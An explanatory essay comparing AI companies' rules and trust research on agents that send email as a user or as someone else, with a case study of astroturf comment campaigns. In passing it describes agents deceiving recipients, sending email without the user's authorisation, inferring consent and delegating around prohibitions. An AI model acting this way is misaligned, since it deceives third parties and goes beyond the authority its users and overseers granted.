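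The other answer is to accept that David has no serious complaint about the thank-you note. Some people will find that easy, particularly if they think of a name as a label that others use more than its owner does. Most would probably feel differently about a note in their own name. A law against such notes would still have to comply with the First Amendment. An AI company's rule would not, because the First Amendment restrains only governments, so a company may forbid its agents to write as David simply because he hasn't agreed.

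## The rules AI companies set for their models and users

AI companies publish two kinds of rules that apply to writing in another person's name. A usage policy binds customers. If Maria has her agent write as David in breach of the policy, her company can lose its account, even if the agent complied. A behaviour document describes how the developer wants the model to act, and the developer uses it in training. It doesn't bind Maria, but the agent may refuse her request because of it. A model may carry out a request that the usage policy forbids or refuse one that the policy allows.

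### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its models, including through another company's product built on Claude. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such policies, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The policy prohibits impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", or to convince people that they are dealing with a human when they are not. It exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The impersonation clause does not mention consent or harm.

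Anthropic's undated help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to impersonate individuals "without their consent". It also forbids using stored credentials to access another person's account without authorisation.

If David has agreed, the answer may differ between these two texts. Under the guidance for agents, Maria seems to have done nothing wrong. Under the main policy she may have, because Tom is still misled about where the message came from. She could argue that a message David authorised is his, but it would be harder to argue that he was its "origin". In an earlier version, from June 2024, Anthropic prohibited misleading others about the origin of content "without consent or legal right", so David's agreement would have been enough. The current policy omits those words, and it is unclear whether the company meant to change the answer.

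Another change in wording helps Maria. As of spring 2026, Anthropic still prohibited impersonating a human by "presenting results as human-generated", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. Read literally, that could have covered a draft that Maria sent as her own work. The current wording prohibits convincing people that they are interacting with a human when they aren't, and Tom is interacting with a human if Maria reads and sends the email.

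OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list "impersonation" with deceit, fraud, scams and spam under a general ban on manipulating or deceiving people. This suggests that OpenAI objects mainly to the deception, but it doesn't define impersonation, so it is unclear whether David's consent matters. A separate clause forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so it doesn't cover uses that the person agreed to or that couldn't confuse anyone. OpenAI's examples are photorealistic images and voices, and a name at the bottom of an email is not obviously a likeness.

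The 17 December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids impersonating an individual, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Taken literally, this forbids the surprise-party email in David's name, because Maria means to deceive Tom. Google does allow for exceptions on educational, artistic and other grounds.

Meta released the Llama 4 family of models for download in April 2025. Its acceptable use policy for them prohibits impersonating another individual "without consent, authorization, or legal right". David's agreement satisfies that clause. But the policy also prohibits representing the models' output as human-generated, so an email in his name that isn't labelled as AI-written might still break it.

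| Text | Date | What makes impersonation wrong | If David agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | 12 November 2026 | Misleading people about origin | Unclear |
| Anthropic, guidance for agents | Undated | Lack of consent | Allowed |
| OpenAI, usage policies | 20 November 2026 | Not defined | Unclear |
| Google, prohibited use policy | 17 December 2024 | Intent to deceive, without disclosure | Forbidden if the aim is to deceive Tom |
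| Meta, Llama 4 policy | April 2025 | Lack of consent, authorisation or legal right | Allowed by this clause |

Whether an AI company's rules allow phishing drills can depend on which section contains the exception for security testing. Anthropic permits authorised security testing in its section on computer networks, but its section on fraud forbids generating content for phishing and has no such exception. A company that wanted Claude to write a drill in its managing director's name would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

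OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter about consequential decisions. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review certain recommendations before anyone acts on them, and the person affected must be told that AI was used. If Maria's agent decided to reject a job applicant, she would need to review the decision and tell the applicant that AI was involved. If she made the decision herself and the agent only wrote the email, Anthropic's extra requirements would not apply.

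### Honesty towards someone who isn't the user

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic does this in the constitution for Claude that it published on 22 January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

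Both companies distinguish what a model asserts from what it writes for someone else. Suppose Maria asks a model to draft a message telling Tom that she is unwell. If she is healthy, she lies to Tom by sending it. The model hasn't told Tom anything, but it still has to decide whether to help her.

Anthropic applies its honesty rules to "sincere assertions", the model's own claims that something is true, and not to persuasive essays or role-play. OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec also limited the honesty rules to the assistant's own first-person statements, and treated requests for help deceiving others as a question of harm. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so it probably keeps this limit.

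It is much less clear who is speaking when an agent answers Tom by itself from Maria's account. The words appear under her name, but she hasn't seen them, and Tom is in practice corresponding with the model. Anthropic's text sets the stricter standard here. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including with white lies. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. If Claude invents an illness so that Tom won't mind moving the meeting, it breaks this standard even if both Tom and Maria are happy with the result.

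Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should distinguish what a user has told them from what they have inferred, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. An agent that sees a medical appointment in a user's calendar should therefore not write that the user is ill. Even a true statement may be wrong to include. In one of the Spec's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues.

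The honesty rules also apply if Tom writes back, "Is this Maria or a bot?" Under the constitution, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely, so it can't reply "It's me". It has no general duty to say it is an AI before he asks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Falsely claiming to be Maria seems to conflict with that. But if Maria reads Tom's question and asks for help answering it, either model can draft "It's me", because that will be true when she sends it.

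### Authority and irreversible actions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command". The company's fixed rules come first, followed by its other system rules, the instructions of the developer who built the application, and then those of the user. Mowshowitz reports that this order is fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Text that the model reads in a document or an email has no authority unless someone higher up grants it, so Tom can't direct Maria's agent just by writing instructions in his reply.

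Several additions from October limit what an agent may infer about its user's wishes. Cornelißen notes that a model should not turn a request made in one context into a lasting preference unless the user says so, and that inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If Maria let the agent confirm Monday's meeting, it shouldn't conclude that it may confirm every future meeting. An agent also may not get around a prohibition by delegating, so if she has told it not to email Tom, it can't ask another agent to do so.

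OpenAI also discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually want as a decision she has already made. The passage is about people who give the model instructions, but the same reasoning ought to stop an agent from assuming David's agreement because he would "obviously" want Thursday's meeting moved.

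David has no place in the chain of command because he is neither the developer nor the user. Under the constitution, his position is much the same as Tom's, in that Claude should consider his interests but need not follow his instructions. Claude should also stay within what it has been asked and authorised to do, and only Anthropic, the business deploying it and the user can give that authorisation. Both documents therefore give a model more help in working out what Maria wants than what David has allowed.

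The 2025 Spec gave sending an email as an example of an action that is difficult or impossible to undo, and asked the model to take extra care with such actions. In an example closer to Maria's work, the October 2026 version says that an agent that pays invoices automatically should stop and ask if the bank details have changed. The rule on controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it. Previously, only OpenAI could. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference. Tom might regret it too, because Maria can now waive the safeguard that protects him from a hasty email.

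Under a related OpenAI rule, which users can't override by default, a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that suspects Tom is a character in an evaluation should still write as though a real supplier will read the email. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. His objection is reasonable for email, since the main effect of the message is that Tom reads it.

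In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for a human is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic also warns that waiting can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to lose less time, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making reversible choices. This advice alone would not stop Claude from sending an email about Monday, because few people would call that destructive.

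### The six messages to Tom

The two behaviour documents agree on most of the ways Maria's agent could write to Tom. The answers below are inferred from the documents' general principles, since neither company discusses these exact cases.

| Step | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent drafts and Maria sends | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. The agent sends after she approves the text | Allowed | Allowed |
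| 3. The agent sends from her account without asking | Judgment: did her instructions cover it, and what would a mistake cost? | Judgment on the same points, but the agent must not deceive Tom |
| 4. The agent writes as "Maria's AI agent" | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5. The agent writes as David, who Maria says has agreed | Judgment, mainly about harm and whether to believe her | Judgment, with deceiving Tom as a further objection |
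| 6. The agent forges David's address | Refuse if it is unlawful or harmful; otherwise no clear answer | Refuse in almost any realistic case |

The clearest difference is in the last two rows. Suppose David has agreed and the email only confirms Monday. Under the Spec, a model could reasonably treat the email as text written at a user's request, find no harm in it and send it. Under the constitution, Claude also has to consider whether it would be deceiving Tom. It might decide that it wouldn't, because David stands behind the message, or it might offer to write "on behalf of David" instead. The constitution allows both answers, so two copies of the same model could reach different ones.

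A model that follows the Spec needs a reason to refuse to use the forged address, such as fraud, a breach of the law or harm to David, and there will usually be one. For Claude, the forged address is itself a reason to refuse, because its only purpose is to make Tom believe something untrue. The most likely exception is a drill that a company has authorised on its own staff.

Models do not always follow these rules. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found consistent gaps between each company's guidelines and its models' behaviour.

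### Which view each company comes closest to

Meta's impersonation clause comes closest to the view that the named person's permission is enough. Google's rule comes closest to the view that only harmful deception should be forbidden, but it is stricter because it forbids impersonation meant to deceive, even if no one is hurt.

Anthropic leans towards the view that an agent should write as itself. Its usage policy addresses misleading people about where content comes from, and its constitution rules out even kind lies. But Anthropic doesn't hold the view in full. Its own Gmail connector can send unlabelled email from a user's account, and its guidance for agents lets people consent to impersonation.

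OpenAI's position is harder to classify. The Model Spec mostly supports the permission view for messages in the user's own name, because it gives so much weight to what she has asked for. The usage policies lean towards requiring a person to review each high-stakes action. The word "impersonation" alone is little evidence of OpenAI's view on a message in David's name. None of the four companies requires a person to send every message.

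### Were the rules written for chatbots?

One criticism of these rules is that they were written with chatbots in mind, so they cover what a model may write much more fully than what it may send. Parts of the current texts support this. Anthropic requires "consumer-facing chatbots or AI agents that communicate directly with external users" to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product interface, but an email has no chat session or product interface. It is also unclear whether Tom is an "external user", or whether an agent that Maria uses at work is consumer-facing. The older Google and Meta clauses are mainly about generated content, and the examples in OpenAI's likeness rule are images and voices.

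Other parts of the rules show that the companies have been catching up with agents. Anthropic added its guidance on agents in August 2025, citing rapid advances in what they could do. Its current policy makes users responsible for actions that their agents take "through tools, browsers, or connected systems", which clearly includes email. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes uses covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions, and its Model Spec addresses payments, side effects and delegation.

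So the criticism is out of date for actions in general, but it still holds for messages in a person's name. None of these texts settles whether an email that Maria hasn't read should end with her name, what would count as David's consent, or who has to obtain it. Anthropic could partly fix this by replacing "chat session" with wording that fits email, as the European Commission did when it gave a labelled message from an agent as an example. OpenAI could start by defining impersonation.

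### Enforcement against users

Anthropic can warn users who break its policy, slow down or limit their access, or close their accounts. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal. Both companies monitor how people use their services.

The cases the two companies have published are mostly about organised abuse. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts with invented political personas. Claude had decided when the accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. This is close to what the current policy calls "scaled impersonation", but the personas were fictitious, so the case is weak evidence of how the company would treat an email in a real colleague's name. Neither company appears to have published a case in which it suspended an ordinary user for having an agent write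 as somebody the user knew.

A company may not apply the penalties it announces. When people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, xAI said it would suspend users who did so, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that little had been done to stop them. That case involved images, which other people could see and report.

Emails are harder to police. If Maria asks her agent to write as David, Anthropic or OpenAI may be able to see the request, but it looks the same whether or not he agreed. The company is most likely to learn of a problem if David or Tom complains, and neither will complain if David agreed and Tom never learns who wrote to him.

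## Whether recipients are wronged when the named person agreed

Tom may be wronged even if David agreed and Tom never finds out. Those who think permission is enough would say that David decides how his name is used, and that Tom received a message David stands behind. Their opponents would say that Tom is being misled, and that David can't consent to that on his behalf. The same disagreement arises when Maria approves what her agent writes as her. The EU's duty to disclose agents supports Tom's complaint, but a legal duty doesn't settle whether an unlabelled message wrongs him.

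### What Tom might lose

Tom could lose three things by not knowing. The first is a true belief about who wrote to him. Losing it often does him no harm, but it affects what he writes back. If he thinks he is answering David, he may mention that Maria has been hard to deal with lately, and Maria will read it. Something similar can happen when only software reads the reply. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an AI agent that took part in group chats. One member had agreed to its presence, but nobody had told the group that a system belonging to one person might store their messages and pictures.

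The second is a true belief about Maria's effort and attention. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, explain this with signalling theory, which holds that a signal is more credible when it is harder to produce. A handwritten apology is better evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes more effort. If an agent can produce a thoughtful email in seconds, the email is weaker evidence that Maria gave Tom any thought.

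The third is a sound basis for trusting the content. When Maria writes that a delivery passed inspection, Tom assumes she knows something about the inspection, and he may judge from her wording how sure she is. If the agent chose the wording and she clicked "approve", he could be wrong about both.

### How people react when they find out

The early experiments had mixed results. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Readers trusted hosts less if they were told that the hosts had used an AI writing assistant. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), this penalty appears where people believe that some of the texts in front of them are AI-written and others aren't, as is the case in Tom's inbox.

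Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by chat. They gave some participants "smart replies", short suggested responses sent with a click, without telling their partners. Partners rated people who used more smart replies as more cooperative, but gave lower ratings the more they suspected someone of using them. Suspicion was only weakly correlated with actual use (a correlation of 0.22). The researchers assigned the smart replies at random, so they could estimate the effect of actual use. The finding about suspicion is only a correlation, and people may suspect that software is writing because they already find their partner cold.

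The best-known recent results come from 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a release from their university, puts the number of participants at more than 5,000, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* puts it at more than 3,000. Students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a human had reviewed the output did not prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the users disclosed it themselves.

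None of those three examples is a personal message, but a later experiment comes closer. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, against 2.81 in the group that saw no mention of AI. The difference is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.46), though its true size is uncertain with so few participants. Those who saw that he had used ChatGPT also considered him less committed and less authentic, and his working practices less typical.

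Zhu and Molnar tested emails with 647 Americans, using four scenarios that covered personal and professional messages. They told one group that the sender had written the email, another that AI had generated it, a third that it could be either, and a fourth nothing about who wrote it. In an account for the University of Michigan, the researchers report that people told about the AI called the sender "lazy" and "insincere", while those told a person had written the same text used words like "genuine" and "thoughtful". People who were told nothing formed nearly identical impressions to those told a human had written it.

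If recipients made allowance for possible AI use, their impression would be a weighted average:

*impression when unsure = (chance a human wrote it × impression of a human writer) + (chance AI wrote it × impression of an AI user)*

Suppose Tom would rate Maria 6 out of 7 if she wrote the email and 4 if AI did. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he should rate her 5. Participants who were told nothing about AI use in effect gave her the 6, although 46% of the sample had used AI tools to write messages in the previous two weeks. Even those who were reminded that AI might be involved formed overly positive impressions.

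This further weakens the comparison with speechwriters, because these recipients apparently did not consider that someone might have had hidden help with an email. But the paper is from January 2025, and people may have become more suspicious since then.

### Effort, character and the kind of message

One explanation for the loss of trust in the sender is that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies with 399 participants. In the first, people read an apology or an accusation from a friend called John, with or without a note that AI had helped to write parts of it. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The score was the first rating divided by the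 sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way about John's warmth, while ratings of 8 and 2 give 0.8, strong evidence that he is warm.

People treated a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence about John, whether it was an apology that reflected well on him or an accusation that reflected badly. In the second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and accusations. If people simply disliked anyone who used AI, the label should have lowered his ratings in every case.

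The kind of message matters too. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan rated the writers of various texts. They were then told what share of each text AI had generated or edited, from none to all of it, and rated the writers again. AI had in fact written every text. Across the 990 before-and-after ratings analysed, ratings fell more when the stated share was larger.

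Three of the texts were personal: an email to an old friend, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital. For these, ratings of how caring the writer was fell by roughly half a point more per question, on a seven-point scale, than for encyclopedia entries, news reports and instructions. Ratings of trustworthiness fell by about a third of a point more, but ratings of competence fell by less. One reader of a hospital letter said they had only wanted encouragement in the friend's "own voice". The design probably exaggerates the effect of a label, because participants formed an impression and then learned it was mistaken. An email labelled at the top would not surprise Tom in that way.

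In a study of workplace email, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals a supervisor's congratulatory message written with a low, medium or high degree of AI help, according to HR Reporter's *Using AI for internal communications?*. They highlighted the AI's contributions, according to USC Marshall. AI made managers' emails look more professional, but managers who relied on it to a medium or high degree for routine messages put their trustworthiness at risk, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*. Some respondents were more forgiving. One told the researchers that a sender may lack the skill to write an efficient message alone, HR Dive reported.

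People can even take AI use as a sign of effort, as most of those interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) did. One woman nearly cried on learning that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, because it showed how hard her mother was trying. Everyone interviewed had used AI for such advice, so they were probably a sympathetic group. But the story fits the conclusion of *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, that people object less to AI itself than to the belief that someone has outsourced personal effort. The mother had plainly thought about her daughter, whereas condolences that an agent sends Tom before Maria has heard the news give him no evidence that she has thought about him.

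### Whether Tom should trust the content less

AI labels seem to damage trust in the sender more reliably than trust in the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of the text equally with and without an AI label, but considered the labelled writers less qualified and less hard-working. There is stronger evidence on the separate question of whether unlabelled AI text misleads readers.

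Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version for each, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

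The readers' impressions shifted on all 29 measures. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, and the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Writers generally did not want to seem more extreme, but warning writers in a follow-up study that AI tended to have this effect didn't make them edit more. So Maria can sincerely approve an email that gives Tom a wrong idea of how strongly she feels.

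Readers also acted on these impressions. In one follow-up, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's author. On average they gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more, and 2.49p more where AI had changed the impression of the writer most. In another follow-up, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive. These results show that an unlabelled message can gain Maria trust that her own words would not have earned. They don't prove that the extra trust was a mistake, since the AI-assisted writers may have been just as honest as the others.

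The main evidence against a disclosure penalty comes from a similar game. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,637 participants. One player wrote a message to persuade another to send points, which were worth ten cents each and tripled when sent. The writer then decided how many to return. Some writers had an AI tool that suggested text as they typed, and some recipients knew the writer had it.

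Disclosure did not meaningfully change how much recipients sent or how much they said they trusted the writer. In the second experiment, messages written without AI earned very slightly more points, whether or not recipients knew about the AI. Writers with the tool took less time to earn about the same trust. These were single exchanges between strangers, and a person still chose every word, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that handles a year of Maria's dealings with Tom.

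### When the agent sends the message

Most of these experiments concern text that AI helped to write, which is closest to drafting. Studies of agents that contact people themselves are newer and mostly address different questions. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) found that people on dating services were more willing to have an agent write to others for them than to receive such messages, by 0.7 standard deviations. A quarter wanted to send agent messages of a kind they would not fully accept themselves. The paper argues for mandatory disclosure because people can't decline contact from an agent if they can't detect it.

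*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied the senders, students who had an OpenClaw agent carry out five tasks, including an email. They generally rated its work as successful, but many regretted that it had acted without their authorisation, most of all when it sent the email. One student who had asked it to send the message still thought it should have waited for someone to review it. This is also a problem for the permission view, because people may agree to delegated sending before they understand what it will feel like.

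Neither study measured how people like Tom react when they learn that an agent sent them a message the named sender had never read. Tom might mind more than the drafting experiments suggest, because Maria had not even seen the message.

### Two readings of the fall in trust

On one reading, trust falls because recipients have learned something that matters to them. Tom thought Maria had taken trouble over his email, and now he knows she hadn't. If she kept quiet because she expected him to think less of her, she was relying on his mistake to keep his good opinion. The dating study supports this argument, since many people want to send messages they would not welcome receiving. If exposure by a third party reduces trust more than an admission does, as Schilke and Reimann found, recipients may resent the concealment as well as the use of AI.

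On the other reading, disclosure penalises harmless help. Readers trusted the Airbnb hosts less even though the hosts had written every word themselves. If Maria is dyslexic, or writes in her third language, she may have thought harder about her email than Tom did about his, yet a label may lead him to call her lazy. Clients might also trust a firm less if they learned that its accountant was an immigrant, but nobody would conclude that the firm owed them that information. Schilke and Reimann warn that without robust enforcement, a disclosure rule would penalise honest people while others hid their AI use.

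The experiments don't show which of these readings is right, because a fall in trust shows that people care about something, but not that they are entitled to know it. People can also have rights they don't care about. If Tom didn't mind strangers opening his post, they would still have no right to open it. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

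A more promising approach is to ask what a message would lead Tom to believe, and whether he will rely on it. "I've been thinking about you all week" would lead him to believe that Maria has been thinking about him, while "Monday at ten is fine" only gives him a reason to turn up then. If Maria knows that a message would give Tom a false belief about something that matters to him, he still has a complaint even though she approved the wording.

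### Scheduling, negotiation and condolence

For routine scheduling, Tom loses very little. He needs the time to be right, and an agent with access to Maria's calendar may be as reliable as she is. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools considered them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they were close to. The group-chat agent handled the whole arrangement of a venue with its owner's friends, and nobody reviewed the booking. None of this measures what recipients of unlabelled scheduling emails think, but it gives little reason to think they are wronged. An invented illness would change that, because Tom might worry about Maria or send flowers.

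In a negotiation, effort matters less and content matters more. The trust games suggest that Tom might not trust Maria less if he knew that AI had helped her. A greater concern is that he doesn't know and takes a confident "we can't go above $10" as a sign of how firm she is. Negotiators have long bluffed and had lawyers polish their letters, so this alone may not wrong him. He has a better complaint if he spends an hour explaining why his steel costs have risen and only an agent with a fixed limit reads the explanation. An agent could also benefit him. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, though these were simple games.

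When Maria sends condolences, she is mostly offering her attention. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which senders of condolences seemed less warm when AI appeared to have helped, and the hospital letter in the Japanese study provides similar evidence. Labeling the note "An AI agent wrote this for Maria" would be accurate but would not solve the problem, since Tom might find it worse than silence. The evidence is a better argument for Maria to write to him herself, perhaps with help finding the words, than for her agent to disclose that it wrote the note.

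The evidence therefore does not support one rule for all three messages. A label on every message would do little for Tom when he is arranging a meeting, might help him in a negotiation, and could hurt him when he is grieving.

### A study that could separate the readings

To find out whether the penalty reflects useful information or prejudice, researchers would have to vary both what the sender does and what the recipient is told. They could recruit people who already write to each other at work and randomly assign each message to one of four methods: the sender writes it, a human assistant writes it, an agent drafts it for the sender to read and approve, or an agent sends it without the sender reading it. They would tell only half the recipients which method was used.

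All participants would agree beforehand that assistants or software might write some of the messages. That could make them more suspicious than usual, but Zhu and Molnar's participants remained trusting even after a reminder. Recipients would then bet small sums on whether the sender knew what the message said and would do what it promised, both of which the researchers could check.

| Result | What it would suggest |
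|---|---|
| Recipients trust senders less after learning of either a human assistant or an agent | They care about the sender's own effort |
| They trust senders less only when AI was involved, even if the sender read and approved the text | They are penalising AI use itself |
| Recipients who know the method bet more accurately | The information helps them, which strengthens the case that senders owe it to them |
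| They trust senders less but bet no more accurately | The penalty falls largely on harmless help |

The bets would work for meetings and negotiations but not for sympathy. Researchers could not ethically test condolences the sender hadn't read on people who had just lost a parent, but thank-you notes would be a reasonable substitute. Afterwards, the researchers could tell every recipient how the note was written and ask whether they would rather have known from the start. Some might think less of the sender and still wish they hadn't been told.

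## Whether an agent can tell that the named person agreed

Even if Tom has no complaint once David has agreed, the agent still has to find out whether David did agree, and usually it has only Maria's word. She could type "David says it's fine to write to Tom for him" whether David said so this morning, said something vaguer last month or has never heard of the plan. The agent will turn away a lot of honest people if it refuses whenever it lacks proof, but if it always believes users, a consent rule protects David only from people who admit they haven't asked him.

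Campaign software now sends public agencies comments in the names of thousands of residents, so the agencies also have to tell whether each person agreed.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

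The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, reports that the public affairs consultant Matt Klink ran the campaign. Klink said CiviClick had made it easy for people to voice their concerns to the board. The company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4% of them would have had to send a message to account for the emails, which seems plausible.

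District staff were still suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several others appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. But a platform that sends messages for people might well use its own address even when they have all agreed.

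Staff then asked 172 of the apparent senders whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

Clevinger has since denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, though he told Takemura that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club campaigner said he was highly skeptical of the denial. Knowing whether the campaign used AI wouldn't establish whether residents agreed, because a firm can put names on form letters without AI and a resident can knowingly approve a letter that AI wrote.

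### What five replies can establish

If the three people who denied sending anything remember correctly, at least three emails went out without consent. Each of those people has grounds for complaint, regardless of how many other senders were genuine. But their replies are very little evidence of whether the people named in the other 20,000 or so emails agreed.

If everyone who didn't reply had agreed, 3 of the 172 messages (1.7%) were unauthorised, but if none of them had agreed, 170 (98.8%) were. At those rates, 20,000 emails would include between about 350 and 19,800 unauthorised messages. Even this range assumes that staff picked the 172 names at random. If they started with the emails that looked most suspicious, the true number could be below 350.

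Three of the five replies (60%) were denials, but five replies are too few to estimate what share of all the emails were fake. Even with a random sample of five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. These five were not a random sample, because they chose to reply. Someone who learns that a stranger has used her name has more reason to answer than someone who remembers clicking "send", so the replies could overstate the share of fakes. They could also understate it, since a forger working from an old mailing list would supply many addresses that nobody reads. Some of the denials may also be mistaken, because people may have tapped a link months earlier and forgotten about it.

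The district was right to say that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. It could telephone a random sample of the people named and ask whether they had agreed. Answers from 400 people would estimate the share who agreed to within about five percentage points, provided that nearly everyone it called answered. The district could also ask CiviClick for its records of what each person saw on the screen and when they pressed the button. If CiviClick collected 20,000 genuine approvals, it should be able to produce records for most of them.

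How much the emails affected the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article. Almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

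### The Bay Area emails and the calls for an investigation

A smaller case near San Francisco has better evidence of missing consent. An industry group called the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to send emails about air pollution rules to board members of the Bay Area Air District. A watchdog group obtained 85 of them through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten that were sent without the named person's consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of the people named, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

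Ten out of 85 is a minimum and shouldn't be read as a rate of 12%, because the Chronicle may not have reached everyone on the list. The Sierra Club also campaigns for the rules that the emails attacked, and its statement includes no reply from Speak4 or the coalition. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but it isn't clear that AI wrote these emails.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered a similar problem by accident when they replied to constituents who seemed to have emailed them about a gas pipeline. The constituents did not know what the replies were about. CiviClick was involved in that campaign too. The commissioners had in effect checked for consent by sending one email each.

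Twenty-two state and local officials wrote to California's attorney general and four district attorneys asking them to investigate both Californian campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. No formal investigation of the Los Angeles case had begun by mid-March 2026, and no prosecutor appears to have announced findings since. Any lawbreaking is therefore still only alleged.

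People who agree to take part in a campaign may not have agreed to the message it sends. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount*, a critical commentary in The Contrarian, reports that a tool run by a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities turned an email opposing Paramount's planned merger into one supporting it. The group called this an error. The person had agreed to send an email about the merger, so asking only whether they had used the tool would not have revealed the problem.

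### California's SB 1159

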